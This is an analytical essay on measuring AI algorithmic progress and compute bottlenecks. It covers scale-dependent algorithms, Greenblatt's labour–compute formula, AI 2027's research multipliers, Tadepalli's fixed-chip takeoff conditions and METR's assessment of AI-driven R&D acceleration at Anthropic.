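The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. That total works out at 2.1x a year since 2012 and is still 6.5 times smaller than Epoch AI's. (An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930x, and some later work uses figures from that version.)

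The exact numbers are very uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating a curve about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. When the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the two slopes by 25%, keeping the curve's value at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. But in every variant, the same two changes accounted for most of the gain.

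The paper may understate scale dependence because it treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant 2x improvement. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman cites two studies in which the benefit grows with compute, to an estimated 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Even if the improvement stayed at 2x, counting it as scale-dependent would raise the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%.

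Better data could explain much of what the reconstruction leaves out, since Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, data improvements from 2019 to 2025 were worth 12x and improvements to the model recipe only 3.7x. Their annual rate implies a combined gain of about 15x. Multiplying the two gains would give 44x, so they overlap as well.

Unlike the Transformer, data improvements may become less useful as scale increases. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare, and Tillman cites a paper in which filtering eventually does harm as compute increases.

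### Why the measured rate depends on the reference

When an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share the same design but use increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because the advantage over those stays at 2x.

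Both results are correct. The first measures the growing disadvantage of working without the Transformer, which no lab faces today. A lab therefore can't use a historical trend of 3x a year to estimate how much it can expect to gain over the algorithms it already uses.

Tillman uses the paper's earlier figures to calculate how much efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown. With compute growing as it did, efficiency improved 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155x, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the Transformer.

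Tadepalli uses a stricter measure, counting only the scale-independent gain of 2.6x, or 1.09x a year. This excludes the Transformer, so it is a lower bound on past progress rather than a fair estimate, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which gains are counted. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined.

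### Gains that need both

The formula for effective compute, A × C, works only if software progress is scale-free, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges. For example, a new algorithm might be worth 1.1x at 10²² FLOP and 4x at 10²⁵ FLOP. Like the earlier numbers, these are hypothetical and come from Davidson. The table shows effective compute in units of the old algorithm.

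| | Training with 10²² FLOP | Training with 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| New algorithm | 1.1 × 10²² | 4 × 10²⁵ |

A lab that starts in the top left and ends in the bottom right increases its effective compute 4,000x. If it adopts the algorithm first, the algorithm contributes 1.1x and compute contributes about 3,600x. If it adds the compute first, compute contributes 1,000x and the algorithm contributes 4x.

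In the earlier example of a 3x lead, each factor was the same size whichever came first, so the order didn't matter on a log scale. Here the size of each factor depends on which comes first, so even on a log scale, software's share is 1% in one order and 17% in the other.

The difference is a factor of about 3.6 that appears only when the lab has both the new algorithm and the extra compute. Splitting it evenly would give software 9% of the credit, but an even split is a convention rather than a measurement. The lab can say that it would have grown 1,000x without the new algorithm and only 1.1x without the extra compute.

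The Transformer's 352x is a gain of this kind. The algorithm appeared in 2017, and part of the gain came later, as labs trained larger models. Calling all of it software progress is reasonable when describing 2023, but misleading when forecasting what research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

### Two labs with the same algorithm

Suppose two labs both use Davidson's imaginary algorithm, one training with 10²⁵ FLOP and the other with 10²⁴. If the benefit rises steadily on a log scale, it is 4x for the larger lab and 2.6x for the smaller. Adopting the algorithm then increases the larger lab's advantage in effective compute from 10x to 15x.

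The formula for splitting a lead would give a software advantage of 1.5x, even though the two labs run identical code. So a smaller lab that copies everything its rival knows can still appear to have worse software. This apparent gap doesn't mean that the rival has a secret or that more research would close it.

The effect can also favour a follower. If a follower had the same algorithm as the leader and twice the training compute, it would have about 2.3 times the leader's effective compute, because the algorithm gives a larger gain when used with more compute.

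Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. They suggest that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20x over the decade, less than the 32x that hardware would gain from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per chip. Data filtering may instead help small developers more, if small models do benefit most from it.

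The effect is small between labs of similar size. With Davidson's numbers, a lab with 1.5x its rival's compute would gain an extra 8% from a shared algorithm.

### Davidson's reply

Scale dependence is a particular problem for forecasts such as AI 2027's takeoff simulation, in which software improves rapidly while hardware stays fixed. If much of the benefit of past algorithms depended on growing compute, new ones should help less when compute stops growing. Davidson accepts the argument but expects the correction to be small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with one they trained months or a year earlier, not with an LSTM. Compute grows too little in that time to inflate the measured gain much.

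He also proposes a way to remove the remaining bias. In his example, the company would train its 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount it used in 2025. It would then work out how much compute the 2025 algorithms need to match this smaller model. His hypothetical figure is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain falls from 3.3x to 2.5x.

The importance of this correction depends on how the estimate is used. On a log scale, it lowers the rate of software progress by 24%. In models of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration without new chips, progress speeds up only if efficiency grows faster than research inputs, so the ratio of the two growth rates must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate of that ratio is 1.07, and a 24% cut would lower it to 0.81. Davidson invented the numbers behind the 24%, so the real correction could be smaller or larger, but even a modest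 one could bring the ratio below 1.

Recent experience gives Davidson some support. Ho wrote in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain this improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause.

But the reply applies only when a company compares its own successive models. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate spans 11 years and a 10-million-fold rise in compute, so it could still contain a large bias. Compute gaps between labs can also be wider than the 3x in Davidson's example. If the bias grew steadily with the ratio of compute, a threefold gap would inflate the measured gain by 1.3x and a tenfold gap by 1.8x.

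Only the companies have the data to settle this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used public data, Ho and colleagues had too few models of different sizes to test for scale dependence. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data his comparison requires, including how well their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale. He and Tillman discuss the case for disclosure in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also calls for efficiency estimates at several scales.

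## Why algorithmic research itself needs compute

Researchers can think up a better algorithm without using any chips, but they have to train models with it to find out whether it works. A leader's extra chips therefore add more to its advantage in algorithms if extra research labour, human or AI, can't easily make up for a shortage of experiments. There is little evidence on how easily it can, and the main forecasts rely on informed guesses.

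### Where research waits for chips

A new idea usually goes through five steps on its way into a commercial model:

1. A researcher proposes a change, such as a new way of filtering training data.
2. An engineer or an AI system writes the code to test it.
3. The team trains a tiny model to find bugs, then a small one to see whether the change helps.
4. If it does, the team repeats the test at a larger scale, because some gains shrink as models grow.
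5. The lab adopts the change in its next large training run.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next). AI systems can speed up both, but they can make an experiment finish sooner on the same chips only by making it smaller or more efficient.

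In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, one big training run uses most of a lab's compute, and the research teams share the rest. Each team trains about one small model a week and debugs its code with even smaller runs in between. The chips rarely sit idle, because one team's experiments run while another team writes code, so a team that could code instantly would often have to wait for chips. Labs can't skip these experiments either, because a mistake in a big run is expensive. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher explains that useful results go to the people planning the big runs, to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute.

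AI 2027's superhuman coder shows how much the waiting could matter. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast. They reached the lower figure by listing ways in which abundant coding labour could get more out of the same chips:

- The lab could give most of its chips to its most valuable project, which would always have another experiment ready (1.5–3x).
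- Teams could redesign their projects around smaller experiments (1.2–2x).
- AI systems could catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early (1.2–2x).
- Each experiment could test more changes at once (1.1–1.5x).

Together, these four factors give 5.8x after a small deduction for the blind spots that identical AI copies would share. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 5x. All four factors are ways of using compute better, so even this estimate assumes that compute is the main bottleneck in research once coding is fast.

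### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the dependence into a formula:

research speed = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Both inputs start at 1. Labour means labour acceleration, which is how many times faster a lab's researchers would have to work without AI to match what AI assistance gives them. The exponents sum to 1, so a lab with 4x the labour and 4x the experiment compute does research 4 times as fast. If only labour rises to 4x, the speed is 4^0.55, which Greenblatt rounds to about 2.15x. The gain is smaller because the faster researchers have only a quarter as much compute for each hour of their work.

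Overall progress speeds up even less. With algorithms supplying two thirds of it, as Greenblatt estimates, and training compute growing at its usual pace, the overall acceleration is

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 × 1 = 1.77

or about 1.75x. To double the overall pace, a lab would need a labour acceleration of about 5.3x.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7 somewhat plausible too. The table shows how much they matter.

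| Exponents (labour / compute) | Software progress with 4x labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour needed to double overall progress | Software progress with 2x experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x | 1.2x |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 5.3x | 1.4x |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x | 1.6x |

The labour needed to double progress varies almost sixfold across this range. Other modellers' estimates differ as widely. As Greenblatt understands it, the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, would require about 8x the labour. In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If that uplift was the 4x productivity gain given in the report, the requirement would be about 40x, which implies a labour exponent of only 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this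 figure and suspects that Anthropic's staff survey did not measure labour acceleration at all.

Labour in the formula also covers everything researchers do, not just coding. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6x speedup in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because the relevant labour includes more than engineering.

The formula gives the speed of research at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30x in either input. The superhuman AI researchers in AI 2027 are beyond that range, since they are 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human staff.

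### The guesses behind AI 2027's multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for superhuman AI researchers comes very close to Greenblatt's formula, though they did not use an explicit production function. They first imagined everyone at OpenBrain working 30 times as fast with the same chips. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, so the estimate depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research.

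Respondents to two informal polls estimated how compute affects the speed of their research. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that 10 times the compute would make a respondent's research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answers were 1.18 times as fast with 10 times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. Estimates for a tenth of the compute ranged from 0.2 times as fast to no slowdown.

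Researchers at leading labs probably depend on compute more than these respondents do, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6x estimate to 0.4x. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and estimated that research would run at 22% of its normal pace. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency gives 6.6x, which they rounded to 7x. Greenblatt's formula gives 30^0.55, or 6.5x.

Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, so the close match is not independent confirmation. Without the adjustment from 0.6x to 0.4x, a similar extrapolation would leave research at 47% of its normal pace and give a speedup of 14x instead of 7x.

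The polls also suggest that losing chips slows research more than gaining chips speeds it up. Greenblatt's exponent implies that 10 times the experiment compute would make research 2.8 times as fast, but the median answer in both polls was 2 times or less. If that is right, a follower would gain less from extra chips than the exponent implies. But the respondents were presumably imagining the same human team with more compute, whereas a lab with automated researchers could also use some of its extra chips to run more of those researchers.

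Starting from 7x, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halve the result because the AI researchers would be less diverse than people. This gives 26x, with a 90% range of 8x to 139x. A survey of five current and former lab employees gave 24x after adjustment, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a final multiplier of 25x. They rejected as too high the 417x they got from the list-of-factors method. The same method produced the superhuman coder's 5x, so the 417x result casts some doubt on that figure as well.

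The multiplier therefore accounts for a shortage of compute, but the simulation does not model any easing of that shortage. Dean projects that experiment compute will grow fivefold during 2027. By Greenblatt's formula, that increase alone would make software research about 2.1 times as fast by the end of the year.

### Experiment compute in the December 2025 model

AI Futures (2025) replaced AI 2027's separate timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single model that treats a lab's supply of experiment compute as an explicit input. This supply can grow during a takeoff, but its growth can slow if chip production, investment or energy runs short.

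The new model separates two ways AI contributes to research. Automated coding lets a lab carry out experiments faster, while research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, lets it learn more from each one. A shortage of experiment compute limits the benefit of faster coding, so further improvements in coding matter less and less. Better taste remains valuable because the lab can learn more with the same chips.

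In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in research taste are usually enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last, even without new chips or better coding. This happens when AI systems' taste improves faster than good experiments become harder to find. In other simulations, the acceleration fades and the lab needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it predicted smaller speedups before then. With Lifland's parameters, it gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full coding automation. Lifland raised this to 30% in his own forecast, partly because a lab with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute, which the model does not account for. AI Futures warns that many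 of the parameters are intuitive guesses, so the model helps clarify the role of compute but does not measure it.

### How well labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics in which each input is raised to a fixed power. Under this formula, adding labour can speed up research without limit even if the stock of chips is fixed, although each further gain takes more labour than the last.

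Sceptics of a software-only takeoff expect a ceiling, because someone eventually has to test the ideas. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, covers both views. With Greenblatt's weights it reads

research speed = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a lack of the other. At exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table holds experiment compute fixed and increases only labour.

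| Elasticity σ | 4x labour | 30x labour | 1,000x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.8x | 2.8x | 3.4x | 3.5x |
| 0.83 | 2.0x | 4.8x | 14x | 49x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.1x | 6.5x | 45x | None |
| 2.58 | 2.5x | 13x | 380x | None |

All four versions give similar speeds with 4 times the labour, so a lab with modest AI assistance would struggle to tell which is right. With 1,000 times the labour, they differ by a factor of more than 100. At an elasticity of 0.61, AI 2027's multiplier of 25 would be impossible with a fixed stock of chips, unless AI systems also learned more from each experiment.

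(The values 0.61 and 0.83 are the baseline and upper limit that Tadepalli uses for substitution between research tasks. They draw on data about labour and capital across the economy, which may be a poor guide to AI research.)

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If labs can easily replace labour with compute, they should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Comparing changes in research compute per employee with changes in relative prices gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

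Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. As models grow, each such experiment takes more compute, so the same research budget buys fewer of them. The cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages, yet labs still shifted their spending towards compute, as if they could not replace the experiments with people. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

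The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one for each lab and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on The Information's report of OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every lab and year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate using that number could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is based on better data, but it changed completely when the size of training runs was added to the regression, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

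Whitfill and Wu's theoretical result is more useful. Suppose AI systems can do everything human researchers do, and a lab's chips stay fixed. If labour and compute are complements, software progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But if that were true, a fixed team of humans with fixed chips could also keep progress accelerating, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress can keep accelerating as long as the returns to research are high enough.

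### Ways around the bottleneck

The main argument that compute is only a weak bottleneck is that researchers could get more out of each experiment. Whitfill and Wu note that researchers could choose and design experiments more carefully, or test ideas on small models and extrapolate. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were good enough, a lab could run a thousand times as many with the same compute.

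Human researchers already extrapolate from small models to larger ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't affect whether progress explodes, so it would matter only if AI systems kept getting better at it. Extrapolation is harder when an algorithm's benefit depends on scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, an algorithm gives a 4x gain at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1x at 10²², so a lab that tested it only at the smaller scale might reject it.

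More efficient algorithms don't necessarily relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. They let a lab do more with its experiment compute, but they also make its best models more capable for the same training compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that if useful experiments have to be close to the scale of the best model, the number a lab can run stays the same.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put more weight on choosing better experiments. They asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. The median answer was 6.25x, of which research taste alone contributed 3.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that these gains level off among the best humans, and guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times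 as well.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same argument against an objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a process you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. According to this objection, if 10% of research time can't be automated, research can never become more than 10 times as fast. They answer that the number of steps needed can also fall. If an AI picks experiments that are twice as valuable, progress doubles even when each one takes as long as before.

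Critics also told Kokotajlo and Lifland that compute is the dominant driver of AI progress, either because experiments matter far more than researchers or because better algorithms are mostly adaptations to larger scale. They agree that compute is important for both training and experiments, and say that their multipliers already account for this, but they disagree with the critics about how tight the bottleneck is. Besides the survey of researchers, they cite the very high pay of top researchers, steady improvement in models at a given compute cost, and the advantages of AI systems that can work together as copies. They also doubt that algorithms will be near their physical limits when AI takes over research.

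The survey is the most relevant of these arguments because its question was about better researchers with the same compute, but its respondents were eight of the forecasters' friends. High pay for researchers fits either view, since if researchers and compute are complements, good researchers become more valuable as a lab gets more chips. Improvement at a fixed amount of compute shows that algorithms matter, but labs found the better algorithms while their compute for experiments was growing.

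### Can progress accelerate on fixed chips?

In a paper that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in October 2026, Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration with no growth in chips or human staff. Tadepalli treats research as a set of complementary tasks and finds that this could happen only if two conditions both hold.

The capability condition is that AI systems take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise those tasks slow the research as a whole, however little compute the automated tasks need. The efficiency condition is that the compute needed to run automated research falls quickly enough. Otherwise a lab that automates more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly across them. Tadepalli measures each condition by a ratio, which must be above 1 for the condition to hold.

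For efficiency, the central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is the yearly log growth in efficiency (0.92, or about 2.5x) divided by the yearly log growth in research staff (0.86, or about 2.4x).

For capability, Tadepalli starts from estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the best AI can complete in half of its attempts. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. If tasks in AI research vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

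Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on ranges chosen to span noisy and partly mismatched data.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations with efficiency rates in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

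The model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experiment compute, human labour, inference compute and training compute as separate shortages that could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

Greenblatt's exponents give a rough idea of how much fixed experiment compute could matter. If experiment compute is fixed and labour has an exponent of 0.55, each gain in AI labour raises research speed by only 55% as much, on a log scale. The efficiency ratio then has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 would fall well short, and roughly 11% of the simulations would meet the efficiency condition instead of 56%. This calculation assumes that experiment compute grew only as fast as staff in the past. If it grew faster, it accounts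 for more of past progress, and the prospects on fixed chips are worse.

When an AI becomes better than any human at choosing experiments, the paper's model also counts this only as an efficiency gain on one task, which leaves out a factor that would help sustain acceleration. In the AI Futures model, the fastest takeoffs come from this improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland's original forecast likewise implied returns of about 4, compared with Davidson's 1.2. They attribute the gap mainly to gains in what AI can do at all, which are hard to measure as savings in compute. Whether acceleration can continue on fixed chips therefore depends heavily on how good AI research taste can become, and Tadepalli's data provide little evidence about that.

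### How much compute goes to experiments

Greenblatt's formula uses a lab's experiment compute, not its total compute. A lab can increase its experiment compute by buying chips or by moving chips from other uses. If OpenBrain raised the share of its compute used for experiments from 4% to 35%, as Dean projects between 2024 and the end of 2027, its research would be 2.7 times as fast under the formula, even without new chips.

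The 4% starting point is probably too low. Denain and Wu's estimate for Epoch AI gives only an upper limit for experiments, because it also includes synthetic data and unreleased models.

The Information's figure, which Whitfill and Wu cite, matches Dean's categories more closely. By that figure, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, while Dean's shares imply a tenth. If research and training together used the 44% of OpenAI's compute that Dean assigns them, experiments used about 11%. In AI 2027's schedule, compute for experiments would then grow about 190-fold by the end of 2027 instead of 500-fold, and the increase in their share to 35% would speed up research by 1.7x instead of 2.7x.

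*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. An estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. This is consistent with the 28% for customers in Dean's 2026 figures, although that is a share of OpenAI's chips rather than of its spending.

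In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures to help the public track AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, during one week in July, AI-driven research used about 12% of research and development compute and safety work used about 6%.

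| Source | Lab and period | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | OpenAI, 2024 | 4% experiments, 40% training runs | All compute |
| The Information | OpenAI, 2024 | 25% research, 75% training | Spending on these two uses |
| Denain and Wu | OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% final runs of released models | Research compute spending |
| Downing | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Less than a third serving customers | All compute spending |
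| EconoTimes | Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | 12% AI-driven research, 6% safety | Research and development compute |

Anthropic's 12% isn't directly comparable to Dean's 4% for experiments. The 12% is a share of research compute, so it would be about 8% of all compute if research took two thirds of the total. It also covers AI-driven research, which sounds closer to Dean's category for running AI researchers (4% of compute in 2026) but may also include the experiments that those AI systems launch. None of Anthropic's figures isolates experiments, so they can't show whether Dean's 6% for 2026 is right.

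Experiment compute can grow quickly even if its share stays constant. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending has been growing 4x a year. If experiments kept the same share and chip prices did not change, the extra compute alone would make research 1.9 times as fast each year under Greenblatt's formula. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the formula to argue that AI itself caused less than half of the company's recent speedup, compared with the 80% he cites from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

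## What measurements inside AI companies show about automated research

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside. The assessment is the most direct public evidence of how much AI speeds up work at a leading lab. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. But the assessment covers only one lab and doesn't establish how much of the speedup depended on extra chips.

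### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

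The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast AECI had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9x |
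| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. At 1.1x, its pace hardly changed.

METR offers two explanations for the lower 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep and put the true acceleration closer to 1.4x. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

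Much of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Anthropic had published an estimate of roughly 1.7x with an earlier model, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9x.

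Progress was already fast in the period METR used for comparison. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, at about the time labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's speedup comes on top of that one. The earlier speedup also shows that a better training method can nearly double the pace of progress without automated research, which is a reason for caution about what caused Anthropic's.

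METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. If that is right, the extra progress counts as software progress, which could have come from AI assistance, more experiment compute or a lucky run of discoveries, among other possible causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025.

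### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that had most informed the conclusions, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup.

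Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence for the 1.9x, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR has some independence because it is funded by donations and takes no fee from the companies it studies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But it depends on those companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work.

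Anthropic's own private estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company privately put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's private indicators. These figures add only limited support because they come from the same company's data.

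In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold speedup of researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra's essay asks how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled. The answer, perhaps 10x, depends on a chain of assumptions:

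1. AI has roughly doubled the pace at which effective compute grows. This treats each point on the index as the same proportional gain in effective compute.
2. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply all of the acceleration. Software progress must then be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2–3x to allow for doubts about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.
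3. Labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. Research speed then rises with the square root of labour, so labour acceleration has to be 4–9x.
4. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, while the human workforce grows at much the same rate as before. AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace, so after several months the labour acceleration may need to be about 10x.

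The second step depends on the share of progress that software used to supply. If the share was half, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double, since 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2. If it was two thirds, an increase to 2.5x is enough.

A 10x labour acceleration is a bigger speedup than a tenfold increase in staff would produce. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up that much no matter how many people it hired.

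The third step squares its input, so small errors at the start of the calculation become large by the end. If AI caused only 80% of the doubling, software progress attributable to AI would be 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, and labour acceleration before the fourth step would be 4.8–6.8x. Starting from METR's 1.4x instead of 2x gives 2.6–3.2x.

Cotra notes that the 10x figure fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12x. Self-reports are weak support for one this high. Respondents to a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026) thought AI had made them a median of 3 times as fast, but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

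Kwa (2026) reached a lower estimate in July from Anthropic's code output. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped them with nothing else, they would now be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive under the same kind of formula that Greenblatt uses for labour and compute.

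This result stays between 2.75x and 2.91x for a wide range of assumptions about how well coding can substitute for other research work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding far more than 8 times as fast to produce that much code. If they are good substitutes, researchers would have spent more time coding, so a smaller coding speedup would be enough.

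The quality of the code affects Kwa's estimate more. The estimate falls to 2.3–2.7x if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to about 2x if AI-written code is also nearly twice as long for the same function. Kwa settles on 2.5x and says others at METR disagree.

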